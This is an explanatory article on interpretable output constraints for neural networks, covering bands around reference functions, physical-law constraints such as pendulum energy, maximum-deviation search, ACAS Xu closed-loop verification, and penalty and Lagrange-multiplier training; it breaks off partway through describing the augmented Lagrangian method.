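# Interpretable constraints on neural network outputs: staying close to a reference function and obeying physical laws

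## What an output constraint is and why one would want it

An output constraint is a stated condition that a neural network's output must meet for every input in a given set. Some constraints come from physics. For example, a model that predicts the motion of a pendulum must not let the pendulum gain energy. Others come from equipment, such as a limit on the force a controller may command from a motor. Still others require the output to agree with something people already trust, such as a formula engineers have used for years. Constraints are useful because people can often write down in one line what a large network must never output, even though nobody can check the network by reading its internal numbers.

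A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. In a discriminative model, y = f(x), the network f predicts an output y from an input x, such as an engine's remaining life from its sensor readings. A policy, which chooses actions for a robot or other controlled machine, is also a function. Its input is the observed state, and its output is an action or a probability distribution over actions.

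Developers usually judge a trained network by its average error on examples held back from training, but this average can hide rare, large errors. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.01 on 9,999 test inputs and by 50 on one more. Its mean error rises from 0.010 to about 0.015, which still looks low. Inputs missing from the test set don't affect the average at all. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) identify grossly unexpected outputs on poorly represented inputs as a key way predictive models cause harm. Their examples are a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C, which is very rare but possible, and a model trained on data from men but applied to women.

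### The general form

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write a constraint as

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for all x in S, where y = f(x).

F is a function, chosen by people, that takes the input and the network's output and returns a number. A value of zero or less means the output is acceptable, and a positive value measures how badly the output breaks the rule. S is the set of inputs over which the constraint should hold. Wei and colleagues call it the certification set, and they want it to contain every input the model might meet, however unlikely. The tolerance τ is the largest violation that people will still accept, so the condition becomes F(x, f(x)) ≤ τ.

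One leading use compares the network with a reference function g, a trusted formula, table, simple model or existing controller. Demanding exact equality would make the network pointless, so the condition is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in S.

In the general form, F is |f(x) − g(x)| and ε is the tolerance. The same condition can be written as |f(x) − g(x)| − ε ≤ 0. The maximum deviation is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| in S, so the constraint holds exactly when the maximum deviation is at most ε.

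The other leading case is a law of physics. Qin and colleagues use a damped pendulum, which loses energy to friction as it swings. Its state consists of its horizontal and vertical position and its angular velocity ω. For a pendulum of mass m and length l at height h, the energy is

E = m·g₀·h + ½·m·l²·ω²,

where g₀ is the acceleration due to gravity. The network takes the present state and predicts the state one time step later. The constraint is E(next state) − E(present state) ≤ 0 for every state in S.

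A pendulum with a 1 kg mass on a 1 m rod has an energy of about 2.46 joules when the mass is 0.2 m above its lowest point and swinging downwards at 1 radian per second. If the network predicts a height of 0.15 m and a speed of 1.5 radians per second, the predicted energy is about 2.60 joules and F is about +0.13, which violates the energy inequality. Gravity alone could have brought the pendulum to no more than 1.41 radians per second at that height, so the predicted speed is about 7 percent too high, an error that would barely change an average over many predictions. The tolerance needs to be chosen carefully because small energy errors can add up. When a simulation feeds each prediction back in as the next input, a tolerance of 0.01 joules per step could let the energy grow by 1 joule over a hundred steps, about 40 percent of the energy the pendulum started with.

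Some constraints compare several outputs. *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning*, from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, gives the example of estimating a phone battery's charge. While the phone is plugged in, the estimate should only rise. Checking this rule requires comparing an earlier estimate with a later one. The general form still covers this case if x stands for a pair of inputs and y for the corresponding pair of outputs.

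### Reading the constraint instead of the network

Here, a constraint is interpretable when a person can read, dispute and test it without understanding the network. An engineer who sees the energy inequality can object that this pendulum has a motor on its pivot, which would make the inequality wrong. A tester can feed states to the network, compute the two energies and look for a positive difference.

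Constraining a network's outputs differs from explaining its inner workings, which means finding out how the network arrives at its outputs, often by building a simpler account of it after training. Wei and colleagues point out that such an account does not fully match the model that makes the predictions, so an unusual input can look harmless in the explanation while the model goes badly wrong on it. An output constraint avoids this mismatch because it applies to the model's actual outputs, but it does not constrain the reasons for them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, counts a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons as unsafe, and no output constraint would detect one.

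Evidence on how well people read formal constraints is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times, such as "always between seconds 10 and 20" or "at some point before second 30". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 33 percent for blind guessing. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on sound rules but less accurate on the faulty ones that a check is supposed to catch. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no detectable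 difference, and people were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the groups with and without active learning did not differ significantly. Both experiments used rules about whole sequences of events, where a reader has to think through every plan the rules permit. An inequality about a single prediction is probably easier, though neither experiment tested one, and Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity within the range they tried. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors. It is therefore best to treat interpretability as a property that a constraint may have for a given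 reader, and to test for it.

### Reasons for wanting one

The most direct reason to constrain a network's outputs is safety. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a rule that an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit. A limit on the commanded speed is just as meaningful on roads unlike any in the training data, where the car's average performance on familiar roads is least useful to an engineer.

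Another reason to constrain a model's outputs is to help experts and regulators accept it. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, as Wei and colleagues described them in 2022, a developer who changes an approved device must either seek a new approval or show "substantial equivalence" to an approved one. A small maximum deviation between the old and new models is evidence of equivalence, and a reviewer can assess it without examining how either model works internally.

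Constraints may also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. Without the battery rule, a network has to learn from examples, across different chargers and temperatures, that the charge does not fall while the phone is plugged in. With the rule built in, every function that breaks it is excluded before training starts, and the examples are needed only to choose among the rest. This benefit depends on the rule being true. If a worn battery loses charge while plugged in, the constrained network will predict its charge incorrectly, and more data will not fix the error.

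The last reason is to resist manipulated inputs. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Qin and colleagues consider an accounting system that reads handwritten amounts and adds them up. Misreading a 1 as a 7 changes the total more than misreading it as a 2, so they constrain the error of the total rather than each digit separately. The expected error must stay below ε for every version of the images that an adversary could produce by changing each pixel by at most a small amount δ.

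### Encouraged, enforced or proved

Methods for constraining a network differ widely in how strongly they ensure that the constraint holds. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss whenever F is positive on a training example. This takes little extra computation and works with almost any F that has a usable gradient. It usually makes violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the constraint, least of all on inputs far from the training examples.

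A hard constraint is built into the network. If the last operation in a motor controller squashes any number into the range from −10 to +10 newtons, no combination of weights and input can produce a command of 11 newtons. The guarantee covers every input that satisfies the assumptions of the design, including inputs nobody thought of. However, somebody has to find a suitable construction for each constraint, which is much easier for a limit on force than for a limit on the error of a sum of digits.

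Verification leaves the network unchanged and tries to prove, after training, that F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 throughout S. A tester can search for an input that makes F as large as possible by following the slope of F uphill from some starting point. A positive value proves that the network violates the constraint, but a violation may exist even if the search finds none, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum. A proof has to cover every input in S. Qin and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard even when F is linear, so exact methods are likely to become intractable as networks grow. Anything that faster methods prove is true, but they may fail to prove some constraints that hold.

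Developers can combine the three approaches. They can use a training penalty to bring a network close to obeying a rule and then try to prove that it does, or they can use the proof method during training so that the finished network is easier to verify. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the choice between a constraint, a training penalty and an architecture depends on the application.

### One output, or behaviour over time

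All the constraints so far apply to single predictions or small groups of them. A controller, however, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state it responds to next. Engineers call a controller and its machine together a closed loop. A rule such as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" applies to the whole loop, so showing that the controller behaves well at each separate step does not prove that the rule holds.

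Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how wide the gap can be between verifying a network's individual outputs and establishing that the whole system is safe. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers first computed the advice as a huge table, which was then compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks. Researchers had spent years verifying single-output properties of these networks, for example that the advice is a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran examined the closed loop, working backwards from near-collisions to see whether any permitted starting position could lead to one. Their assumptions were generous: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an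 intruder flying in a straight line.

Their method usually found near-collisions in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system's advice turned it back toward that path. Random testing would have made the system look very safe. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, about 17 per batch ended in a near-collision, or one in 88,000. When the altitude difference was changing, most batches contained none. Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and any intruder speed within the operating range; another covers only an aircraft at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. Both proofs hold only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. In the original system, they found another near-collision with the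 aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

Rules about behaviour over time need a language with words such as "always" and "eventually", which temporal logics provide. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people either write such rules themselves, sometimes in structured English that software translates into formulas, or have an algorithm infer them from examples of good and bad behaviour. Inference saves labour, but somebody still has to read the inferred rule and decide whether it is right, a task the capture-the-flag players did badly.

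### Who chooses the constraint

People who know the application have to choose F, g, ε and S, because the mathematics does not supply them, and a guarantee is only as good as those choices. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The procedure returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. Learned components make all three inputs harder to supply. For a module that recognises pedestrians in camera images, it is unclear even what property to prove, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

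Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead of the recognition module alone. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write and does not mention the module. For testing the module by itself, they think an approximate specification, inferred from observed behaviour, could suffice. Specifying the whole system makes the property easier to write but moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment. They concede that it may be impossible to list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, let alone everything the traffic might do.

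A badly chosen F can be too weak. A network that predicts that every pendulum immediately comes to rest at its lowest point satisfies the energy inequality but is useless. The reference function g can also be poor. Wei and colleagues stress that a large deviation may be legitimate because the new model has learned a useful pattern that the old one lacks. A very small ε then forces the network to copy the old model's mistakes, while a very large one permits the outputs that the constraint was meant to exclude. The right ε depends on the setting. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but *Science of Safe AI* rates the same spill as more harmful in the home of someone who needs assistance. Specifying what to require is hard even for professionals who prove software correct. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of such practitioners, one participant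 remarked that specifications are harder to understand than the code.

The input set S is the easiest choice to overlook. For a model with a handful of numerical inputs, S can be every combination of values within physical limits. For images, almost every combination of pixels is noise, so researchers usually take small neighbourhoods around known examples. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the neighbourhoods they could verify were too small to cover the images in the test set. Even a correct proof of this kind can therefore apply to hardly any image the network will receive in use. They instead defined S by patterns of activity inside the network, which lets a proof cover much more of the input space, including 84 percent of a standard collection of handwritten digits. But such a set is impractical to define by hand, as *Learning Minimal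 Neural Specifications* (2024) acknowledges, and a person has to examine the network itself to learn which inputs the guarantee covers.

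## Keeping a model within a stated distance of a reference function

To keep a model close to a reference function, engineers can either train it freely and then measure how far its outputs stray, or build the permitted distance into the model so that no input can push its output any further. Measuring works on existing models and shows which inputs cause the largest disagreements. Building in the distance guarantees, before training starts, that the model will stay within it, but the quality of the reference then limits how good the model can be.

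### Measuring the maximum deviation

Wei and colleagues write the maximum deviation in a more general form than the largest |f(x) − g(x)|:

max over x in S of D(f(x), g(x)),

where D is any suitable measure of the distance between two outputs. For a yes-or-no classifier, they compare the predicted probabilities instead of the final answers. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite answers but differ by only 0.02.

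The simplest reference g is a constant, such as the average outcome, but Wei and colleagues list three richer sources. The first is a model that a profession already trusts, such as the FICO credit score in lending or CHADS₂, a short points system for stroke risk. The second is a readable machine-learning model that experts have checked. Engineers in semiconductor plants, for example, often want decision trees of their manufacturing processes, and they accept a tree only if its pressures, gas flows and temperatures make sense. The third is a model with a long record in use, even if nobody fully understands it. An online shop, for instance, can compare each new version of its recommendation model with the version it has been running. Controllers such as the ACAS Xu table and policies that output probabilities can also serve as references.

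Wei and colleagues build the certification set S by drawing a box around each example in a data set, letting every numerical feature vary by up to r standard deviations. S is the union of these boxes. When r = 0, S contains only the examples themselves.

### Exact answers for trees and additive models

The maximum deviation over infinitely many inputs is easy to find for some models, such as decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no conditions and gives the same output for all inputs in the same group, called a leaf. If f and g are both trees, their deviation is constant within each overlap between a leaf of f and a leaf of g, so comparing their outputs once per overlap gives the exact maximum.

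Suppose a bank's reference tree predicts a 0.8 probability of approval when debt payments take at most 50 percent of an applicant's income, and 0.2 above that. A new tree predicts 0.9 up to 40 percent. Above 40 percent, it predicts 0.7 for applicants who requested preapproval and 0.4 for the rest. The deviations are:

| Leaf of the new tree | Reference leaf: at most 50% (0.8) | Reference leaf: above 50% (0.2) |
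|---|---|---|
| At most 40% (0.9) | 0.1 | no overlap |
| Above 40%, preapproval requested (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Above 40%, no preapproval request (0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The maximum deviation, 0.5, occurs for applicants with debt payments above 50 percent who requested preapproval. Five comparisons cover every possible applicant. In general, trees with L and L₀ leaves need at most L × L₀ comparisons.

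An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input feature and adds them up. If f and g are both additive, so is f − g, and its largest value is the sum of each feature's largest contribution to it. Suppose f and g predict a building's heating demand, and floor area contributes between −2 and +5 kilowatts to f − g, outdoor temperature between −4 and +2, and the number of occupants between −1 and +1. Then f can exceed g by at most 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 kilowatts and fall below it by at most 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the maximum deviation is 8 kilowatts. With ten features of 100 possible values each, this method needs 1,000 evaluations, whereas trying every combination would take 10²⁰. If g is a tree instead, the same calculation works inside each of its leaves.

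The shortcut depends on each feature being able to take its worst value regardless of the others, but real features often restrict one another. When Wei and colleagues applied the method to census data, some of the inputs with the largest deviations had impossible combinations of features, such as a husband recorded as female, although the conflicting features had little effect on the result. Including impossible inputs can't hide a real deviation, but it can overstate the maximum.

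### Bounds and searches for other models

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its output is constant on any region where one leaf from each tree overlaps, but 100 trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Wei and colleagues build these combinations one tree at a time. A complete combination gives a deviation that occurs, which is a lower bound on the maximum deviation. For an incomplete combination, they calculate an upper bound on the deviation it could reach. To do this, they use the most extreme leaf from each remaining tree that overlaps the leaves already chosen, without checking that these extreme leaves overlap one another. If the upper bound is below the largest deviation found so far, they discard the combination.

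This search can stop at any time, and the true maximum lies between the two bounds. Wei and colleagues let it run for two hours. On the census data, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest, possibly because averaging over more trees makes the output smoother.

Testers who can only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs have to search for a large deviation, and the largest one they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Wei and colleagues borrow a theoretical limit on the gap between the two. With q tests, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln q / q)^(1/(v+2)) or faster, where v reflects how much of the input space has nearly the largest deviation. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 100 times as many tests if v is 0 and about 10 billion times as many if v is 8. When the model and the reference function both consist of a few known pieces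 and change at a limited rate within each, the exponent is at least 1/(d + 2) for d inputs, but v can be much larger than d for an irregular black box. The formulas contain unknown constants, so they can't be used to calculate the gap after a given search. In 2022, Wei and colleagues left methods tailored to neural networks to future work, and integer programming is suited to this task.

Testing individual inputs can prove an upper bound on the maximum deviation over S if there is a known limit on how fast f and g change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K per unit of distance between inputs. If f and g have constants K_f and K_g, then |f − g| changes by at most K_f + K_g per unit. Suppose the two constants add up to 5 and every input in S lies within 0.01 of a tested input. The maximum deviation is then at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 above the largest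 deviation found in the tests.

Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, uses this argument to prove that a standard global search comes within any chosen margin of the true maximum after enough steps. The number of steps can be too large to be practical. For one input between 0 and 1, 50 evenly spaced tests are enough to put every point within 0.01 of a test. For ten inputs, a grid with 50 values for each has about 10¹⁷ points and still leaves some points farther than that from the nearest test.

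Bemporad also uses the search to reduce the maximum deviation during training. His method fits a network to samples of g by minimising the largest error instead of the average. It then searches S for the input with the largest error, adds that input to the training samples and repeats. This suits a network meant to copy g, for example because g is slow to compute, but does not help when the network is supposed to improve on g.

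### What large deviations revealed

In their case studies, Wei and colleagues compared readable models with small decision trees. One data set, Adult Income, contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The reference was a tree with eight leaves. The new model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model in which people can plot each feature's contribution as a curve.

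As Wei and colleagues widened the boxes around the test examples, the capital loss in one set of inputs where the model deviated greatly from the reference settled between $1,598 and $1,759. The curve for capital loss dips suddenly in this interval, which lowers the predicted chance of a high income. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip looks like an accident of training. Wei and colleagues flagged it for investigation but did not establish its cause. An expert could also have spotted the dip on the plot, but the search pointed to this one interval of one feature automatically.

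The other main case study used US mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was again a tree with eight leaves, and the new model was another explainable boosting machine. The new model's predictions were furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52 percent of income. The tree gave these applicants a low probability of approval, but the new model gave them a much higher one, largely because they had requested preapproval. A lender might conclude that the tree was right and the new model put too much weight on the request.

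The largest deviations in the opposite direction occurred in one leaf of the tree, which gave a probability of 0.652 to a broad group of middling applications. The new model predicted much lower probabilities for the weakest of them, whose applicants earned at most $28,500, had debt payments at 52 percent of income, and sought a loan slightly larger than the value of a $120,000 property. A lender might prefer the new model in this case, because the tree treats very different applications alike. Both verdicts are only Wei and colleagues' suggestions of what an expert might conclude. The cases show that the method finds disagreements worth discussing, but they don't measure how well experts would resolve them.

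For the additive and linear models in both data sets, the maximum deviation was larger with boxes of positive width than with the test examples alone, so testing only on existing examples would have missed part of the disagreement. In a third data set, of consumer loans, a linear model deviated much further from its reference than an additive one did. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because the additive model's curves level off, while a linear contribution keeps growing with its feature. The debt-to-income ratio in the loan data can reach 999 percent. Limiting the size of the correction would stop this kind of growth in any model.

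### Building the band into the model

The simplest way to impose the limit is to let a network correct the reference by a bounded amount:

f(x) = g(x) + ε·tanh(h(x)).

A model f stays within a distance ε of a reference function g if it is defined as f(x) = g(x) + ε·tanh(h(x)), where h is a neural network whose output can be any number. Because tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, |f(x) − g(x)| = ε·|tanh(h(x))| ≤ ε. This bound doesn't depend on the weights of h or the training data, so it holds for every input on which g and h return finite numbers. The drawback is that g has to run alongside the network for every prediction.

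Clipping gives the same guarantee. A network n predicts the whole output, and a final step moves any value outside the band to the nearest edge:

f(x) = min(max(n(x), g(x) − ε), g(x) + ε).

Suppose g predicts that an engine has 100 hours of life left, and ε is 10 hours. If h(x) is 0.5, then tanh(0.5) is about 0.46, so the bounded correction adds about 4.6 hours and the model predicts 104.6 hours. If h(x) is 1,000, the model predicts 110 hours. Clipping leaves a network output of 104.6 hours unchanged and reduces an output of 1,100 hours to 110.

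The two constructions behave differently during training, which adjusts each weight according to how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. In the bounded correction, the output's slope with respect to h is ε·(1 − tanh²(h)), which shrinks towards the edge of the band and slows learning there. In the engine example, the slope is 10 at the centre of the band, 1.9 when the output is 109 hours and about 0.2 when it is 109.9 hours.

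Clipping has a slope of 1 up to the edge of the allowed range and a slope of zero beyond it. Suppose the upper limit is 110 hours, the network predicts 112, and the true answer is 105. The clipped output is 110 and stays there after a small change in the weights, so this example provides no signal for correcting the error. Developers can train the network without clipping and clip only in use, but then they are training a slightly different function from the one they use.

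Bemporad describes a smooth version of clipping that avoids the zero slope. For a band from l to u, it replaces the network's output y with

u + (1/η)·ln[(1 + e^(−η(y − l))) / (1 + e^(−η(y − u)))].

The result always stays in the band, and a larger η makes the corners sharper. With η = 1 and a band from 90 to 110 hours, an output of 105 becomes 104.99, with a slope of 0.99. An output of 112 becomes 109.87, with a slope of 0.12, so training can still correct it.

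*HiPreNets* (2025) trained a model, found the input with the largest remaining error, and trained a small extra network to correct the model around that point. Without a limit on their size, the corrections were orders of magnitude too large on slightly different inputs and made the predictions far worse. *HiPreNets* then used tanh to keep the correction no larger than the biggest measured error.

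*Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (Zhao and Qiao, 2026) shows how much accuracy a bounded correction can add to a good reference when predicting the size of price swings in eight stock indices. Zhao and Qiao first fit the reference, a simple regression on recent daily, weekly and monthly averages, and then freeze it. A neural network adds a correction that starts at zero and can never exceed one unit of volatility. They apply the correction on a transformed scale that keeps the forecast positive, and they prove that the transformation cannot enlarge it.

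The corrected forecasts had 1.70 percent less squared error than the reference one trading date ahead, about the same error at five dates, and 1.13 percent less at 22 dates. When Zhao and Qiao retrained each model from five random starting points, the standard deviation of the one-date error was 0.00057 for their model, compared with 0.0126 and 0.0373 for two neural competitors that adjust the regression during training. The competitors differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show how much of their model's greater stability comes from the cap.

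### Letting the band vary

A single ε rarely suits every input. An error of 10 hours hardly matters when an engine has 1,000 hours left, but it matters a great deal when it has 10. Replacing ε with a positive function ε(x) leaves the proof unchanged:

f(x) = g(x) + ε(x)·tanh(h(x)), so |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε(x).

An engineer could set the allowed distance ε(x) to 5 percent of the reference g(x), but never less than 2 hours. The engineer needs to fix ε(x) before training, or at least cap it, because otherwise training could fit any difficult example by widening the band. Zhao and Qiao let their network shrink its own corrections based on inputs that include how many recent observations are missing because markets were closed, but the only guaranteed limit on a correction is the fixed ceiling of one unit.

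The band can also be lopsided. Overestimating an engine's remaining life is more dangerous than underestimating it, so an engineer might allow corrections of +5 hours but −20. With lower edge lo(x) and upper edge up(x), a suitable form is

f(x) = lo(x) + σ(h(x))·(up(x) − lo(x)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If g(x) is 100 and h(x) is 0, the output is 92.5, the middle of the band. For a symmetric band, this formula is the same as the tanh version with h(x) halved.

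In some regions, people may want the model to match the reference function exactly. Bemporad blends the reference function g with the neural network n as f(x) = δ(x)·g(x) + (1 − δ(x))·n(x), where δ is exactly 1 on a chosen set of inputs and falls towards 0 away from it. The output equals g on that set, but the blend alone doesn't limit how far the output can be from g elsewhere.

Bemporad also shows how to find an error bound that varies with the input x for a network that is already trained. He fits a positive function e(x) that covers the errors at sampled inputs as tightly as possible. He then searches S for the largest ratio κ of actual error to e(x). If the search finds the true maximum, κ·e(x) bounds the error everywhere in S.

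### Intervals from the reference, region by region

Some references are too slow to run at every prediction, and others are simulators that people can sample but not write as a formula. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) run the reference in advance and store the results. They apply their method to models that predict the next state of a car, a drone or a patient from the current state and the control input.

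The method first chooses a few hundred or a few thousand representative inputs, called memories. Each memory defines a region of inputs that are closer to it than to its neighbours. The method then samples inputs in every region, runs the reference on them and records the smallest and largest value of each output. Those two values become lo(x) and up(x) in the formula above, so the network's output can never leave the interval for its region. At prediction time, the software only has to find the region and look up the interval.

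The guarantee holds even though sampling will usually miss the reference's true extremes. Suppose the network outputs a value z between the recorded minimum and maximum. If the reference is continuous, it must equal z at some point in the region. The reference changes by at most L·d between any two points in the region, where L is its Lipschitz constant and d is the region's diameter, so the network's output differs from the reference by at most L·d. With L = 2 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.2.

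The bound fails if the reference function has a jump or if the estimate of L is too low. It also becomes useless in very large regions, such as those that extend beyond the sampled inputs. The intervals change abruptly from one region to the next, so the network's predictions can jump at the borders.

For the car, Sridhar and colleagues collected 15,000 training examples from CARLA, a driving simulator. The reference was a simple set of equations for vehicle motion, under which a car at rest stays at rest when no control is applied. When the car started at rest and received no control for 20 time steps, an unconstrained network and one trained with penalties for straying from the reference both predicted that it would drift away. The confined networks predicted little or no movement. Some probably predicted slight movement because a region around the resting state also contains slowly moving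 cars, which gives the interval some width.

On examples of cars at rest, the average violation of the constraint was about 10,000 times smaller than for the other two networks, and the largest violation was about 1,000 times smaller. Sridhar and colleagues plot the effect on accuracy but do not give a number. They describe the prediction error on ordinary driving as similar to or slightly higher than that of the other networks. Violations shrank further as they raised the number of memories from 500 to 2,500.

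Their test on an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, shows a limit of staying close to a reference. In the reference model, more insulin always lowers the predicted blood glucose. Sridhar and colleagues increased the insulin in test cases and recorded how far each network violated this rule:

| Network | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
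| No constraint | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Trained with penalties | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Confined, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Confined, 1,500 memories | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Confined, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

Confinement made violations much smaller but did not eliminate them, because a function can stay close to one that always decreases and still increase in places. If the direction of the effect matters, engineers need to constrain it directly.

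### When the reference is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the reference may be wrong, in which case staying close to it preserves its errors. Let t(x) be the true answer and e the reference's error, |g(x) − t(x)|. Since f(x) is within ε of g(x), the triangle inequality gives

e − ε ≤ |f(x) − t(x)| ≤ e + ε.

Keeping a model within ε of g leaves the largest unavoidable errors where g is least accurate. If g predicts 100 hours of engine life, ε is 10 and the true figure is 130, the best possible output is 110. More data or training cannot remove the remaining error of 20 hours.

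By the inequality, a limit on how far f deviates from g also limits f's error only if people know how wrong g can be. Suppose engineers have established that g is never off by more than 15 hours. They can then guarantee only that f is never off by more than 25 hours, a weaker guarantee than g alone gives. They accept this in the hope that f's typical error will be smaller, and they have to test whether it is.

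Sridhar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much their method can reduce accuracy, but the proof assumes that the true system stays within the permitted distance of the reference. If the unconstrained network's error never exceeds some amount, the constrained network's error is at most twice that amount plus a term that shrinks as the regions get smaller. The bound doesn't hold when the reference is badly wrong. If the true next speed is 10 metres per second and every reference value in the region is close to 0, constraining even a perfect network gives it an error of about 10 metres per second.

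One reply is to widen the band where the reference is less accurate. With enough data, engineers can compare g with measured outcomes in each part of S and choose ε(x) to cover most of the errors they see. Where g is already accurate, a narrow band loses little accuracy. This method works least well for rare inputs, where the band is most needed. Without measured outcomes, engineers can't tell whether the network's departure from g reflects a real pattern or an error. Choosing a narrow band then means judging g to be the safer guess, which is reasonable for a law of physics used within its known limits but much less so for a rule of thumb.

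Wei and colleagues, by contrast, treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than a fault. They think it would be too simplistic to make the maximum deviation another score to minimise when choosing a model. For the mortgage tree's crude leaf, the better response might be to improve the reference. They also suggest that a system could decline to predict on extreme inputs where two models disagree.

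People can keep reviewing a model after it is in use. If a bounded model's output is often at the edge of its band, either the network is poor or the band is too tight, and reviewers can use measured outcomes to tell which. Review takes people's time and only works when a decision can wait, so it suits loan applications, which an officer can look at again the next day, but not motor controllers, which have to act within milliseconds.

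Wei and colleagues also think that using more than one reference may help. It makes a single mistake less likely to go unnoticed. If one formula gives 100 hours and another gives 115, each with a tolerance of 10, the output must lie between 105 and 110. If the second formula gives 130 instead, no output satisfies both constraints, and engineers learn that at least one formula or tolerance is wrong. For tasks with no general reference, such as driving, Wei and colleagues suggest local references, such as stopping or turning when an obstacle is ahead.

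They also warn that someone could choose a reference to hide a model's faults. A lender whose new model treats some applicants unfairly could compare it with an older model that has the same bias, and the maximum deviation would be small. They recommend open documentation, with a reliable record of where the reference came from.

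## Training with penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A band around a reference function is easy to build into a network because engineers know the lower and upper limits of every output. Other constraints are harder to build in. The equation for heat spreading along a metal rod, for example, relates how fast the temperature changes over time to how it varies along the rod, so it restricts the whole function rather than one output at a time. Developers can still use such an equation as a soft constraint by penalising violations during training.

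### The penalty method

The usual penalty is the squared violation multiplied by a positive number λ:

loss = prediction error + λ·max(0, F(x, f(x)))²,

averaged over the training examples. The max makes the penalty zero when the output obeys the constraint. If the constraint is an equation, F = 0, the penalty is λ·F². Developers can add several penalties at once. Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, list penalties that discourage a model from being unstable as well as penalties for breaking physical laws.

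An example with a single number y in place of a network shows why violations remain. Suppose the data pull y towards 1, but the constraint is y ≤ 0.8. Training minimises

(y − 1)² + λ·max(0, y − 0.8)².

The minimum is at y = (1 + 0.8λ)/(1 + λ), which exceeds the limit by 0.2/(1 + λ). The violation is 0.1 when λ is 1, 0.02 when λ is 9 and 0.002 when λ is 99. It never reaches zero because the squared penalty has no slope at y = 0.8, while the prediction error has a slope of magnitude 0.4 there, so the two slopes can cancel only beyond the limit.

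A very large λ makes training slow. Suppose the data also pull a second output, z, towards 1, and z has no constraint. With λ = 99, the loss curves 100 times as sharply in y as in z. Training then needs a step size below 0.01, because with a larger one y keeps jumping across the limit instead of settling. With such a small step size, the error in z shrinks by less than 2 percent per step.

An unsquared penalty, λ·max(0, y − 0.8), avoids the leftover violation. Its slope beyond the limit is λ, so any λ of at least 0.4 keeps y at exactly 0.8. But the slope jumps at the limit, which makes it hard for training to converge, and developers don't know the necessary λ in advance.

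In a real network, how strongly the data pull on the output varies from input to input, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. A penalty therefore cannot guarantee that the violation ends up below a chosen size, as Jergensen points out in *Neural network optimization under PDE constraints*.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier μ is the amount added to the loss per unit of violation. In the example, the loss becomes (y − 1)² + μ·(y − 0.8), which has its minimum at y = 1 − μ/2. With μ = 0.4, the minimum is at exactly 0.8. Engineers can also use the multiplier to estimate the effect of relaxing the constraint. Raising the limit by a small amount would reduce the squared error by about 0.4 times that amount.

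The augmented Lagrangian method finds the right price by combining a multiplier with a penalty:

1. Start with μ = 0 and train the network to minimise the prediction error plus μ·F + λ·F².
2. Measure the remaining violation F.
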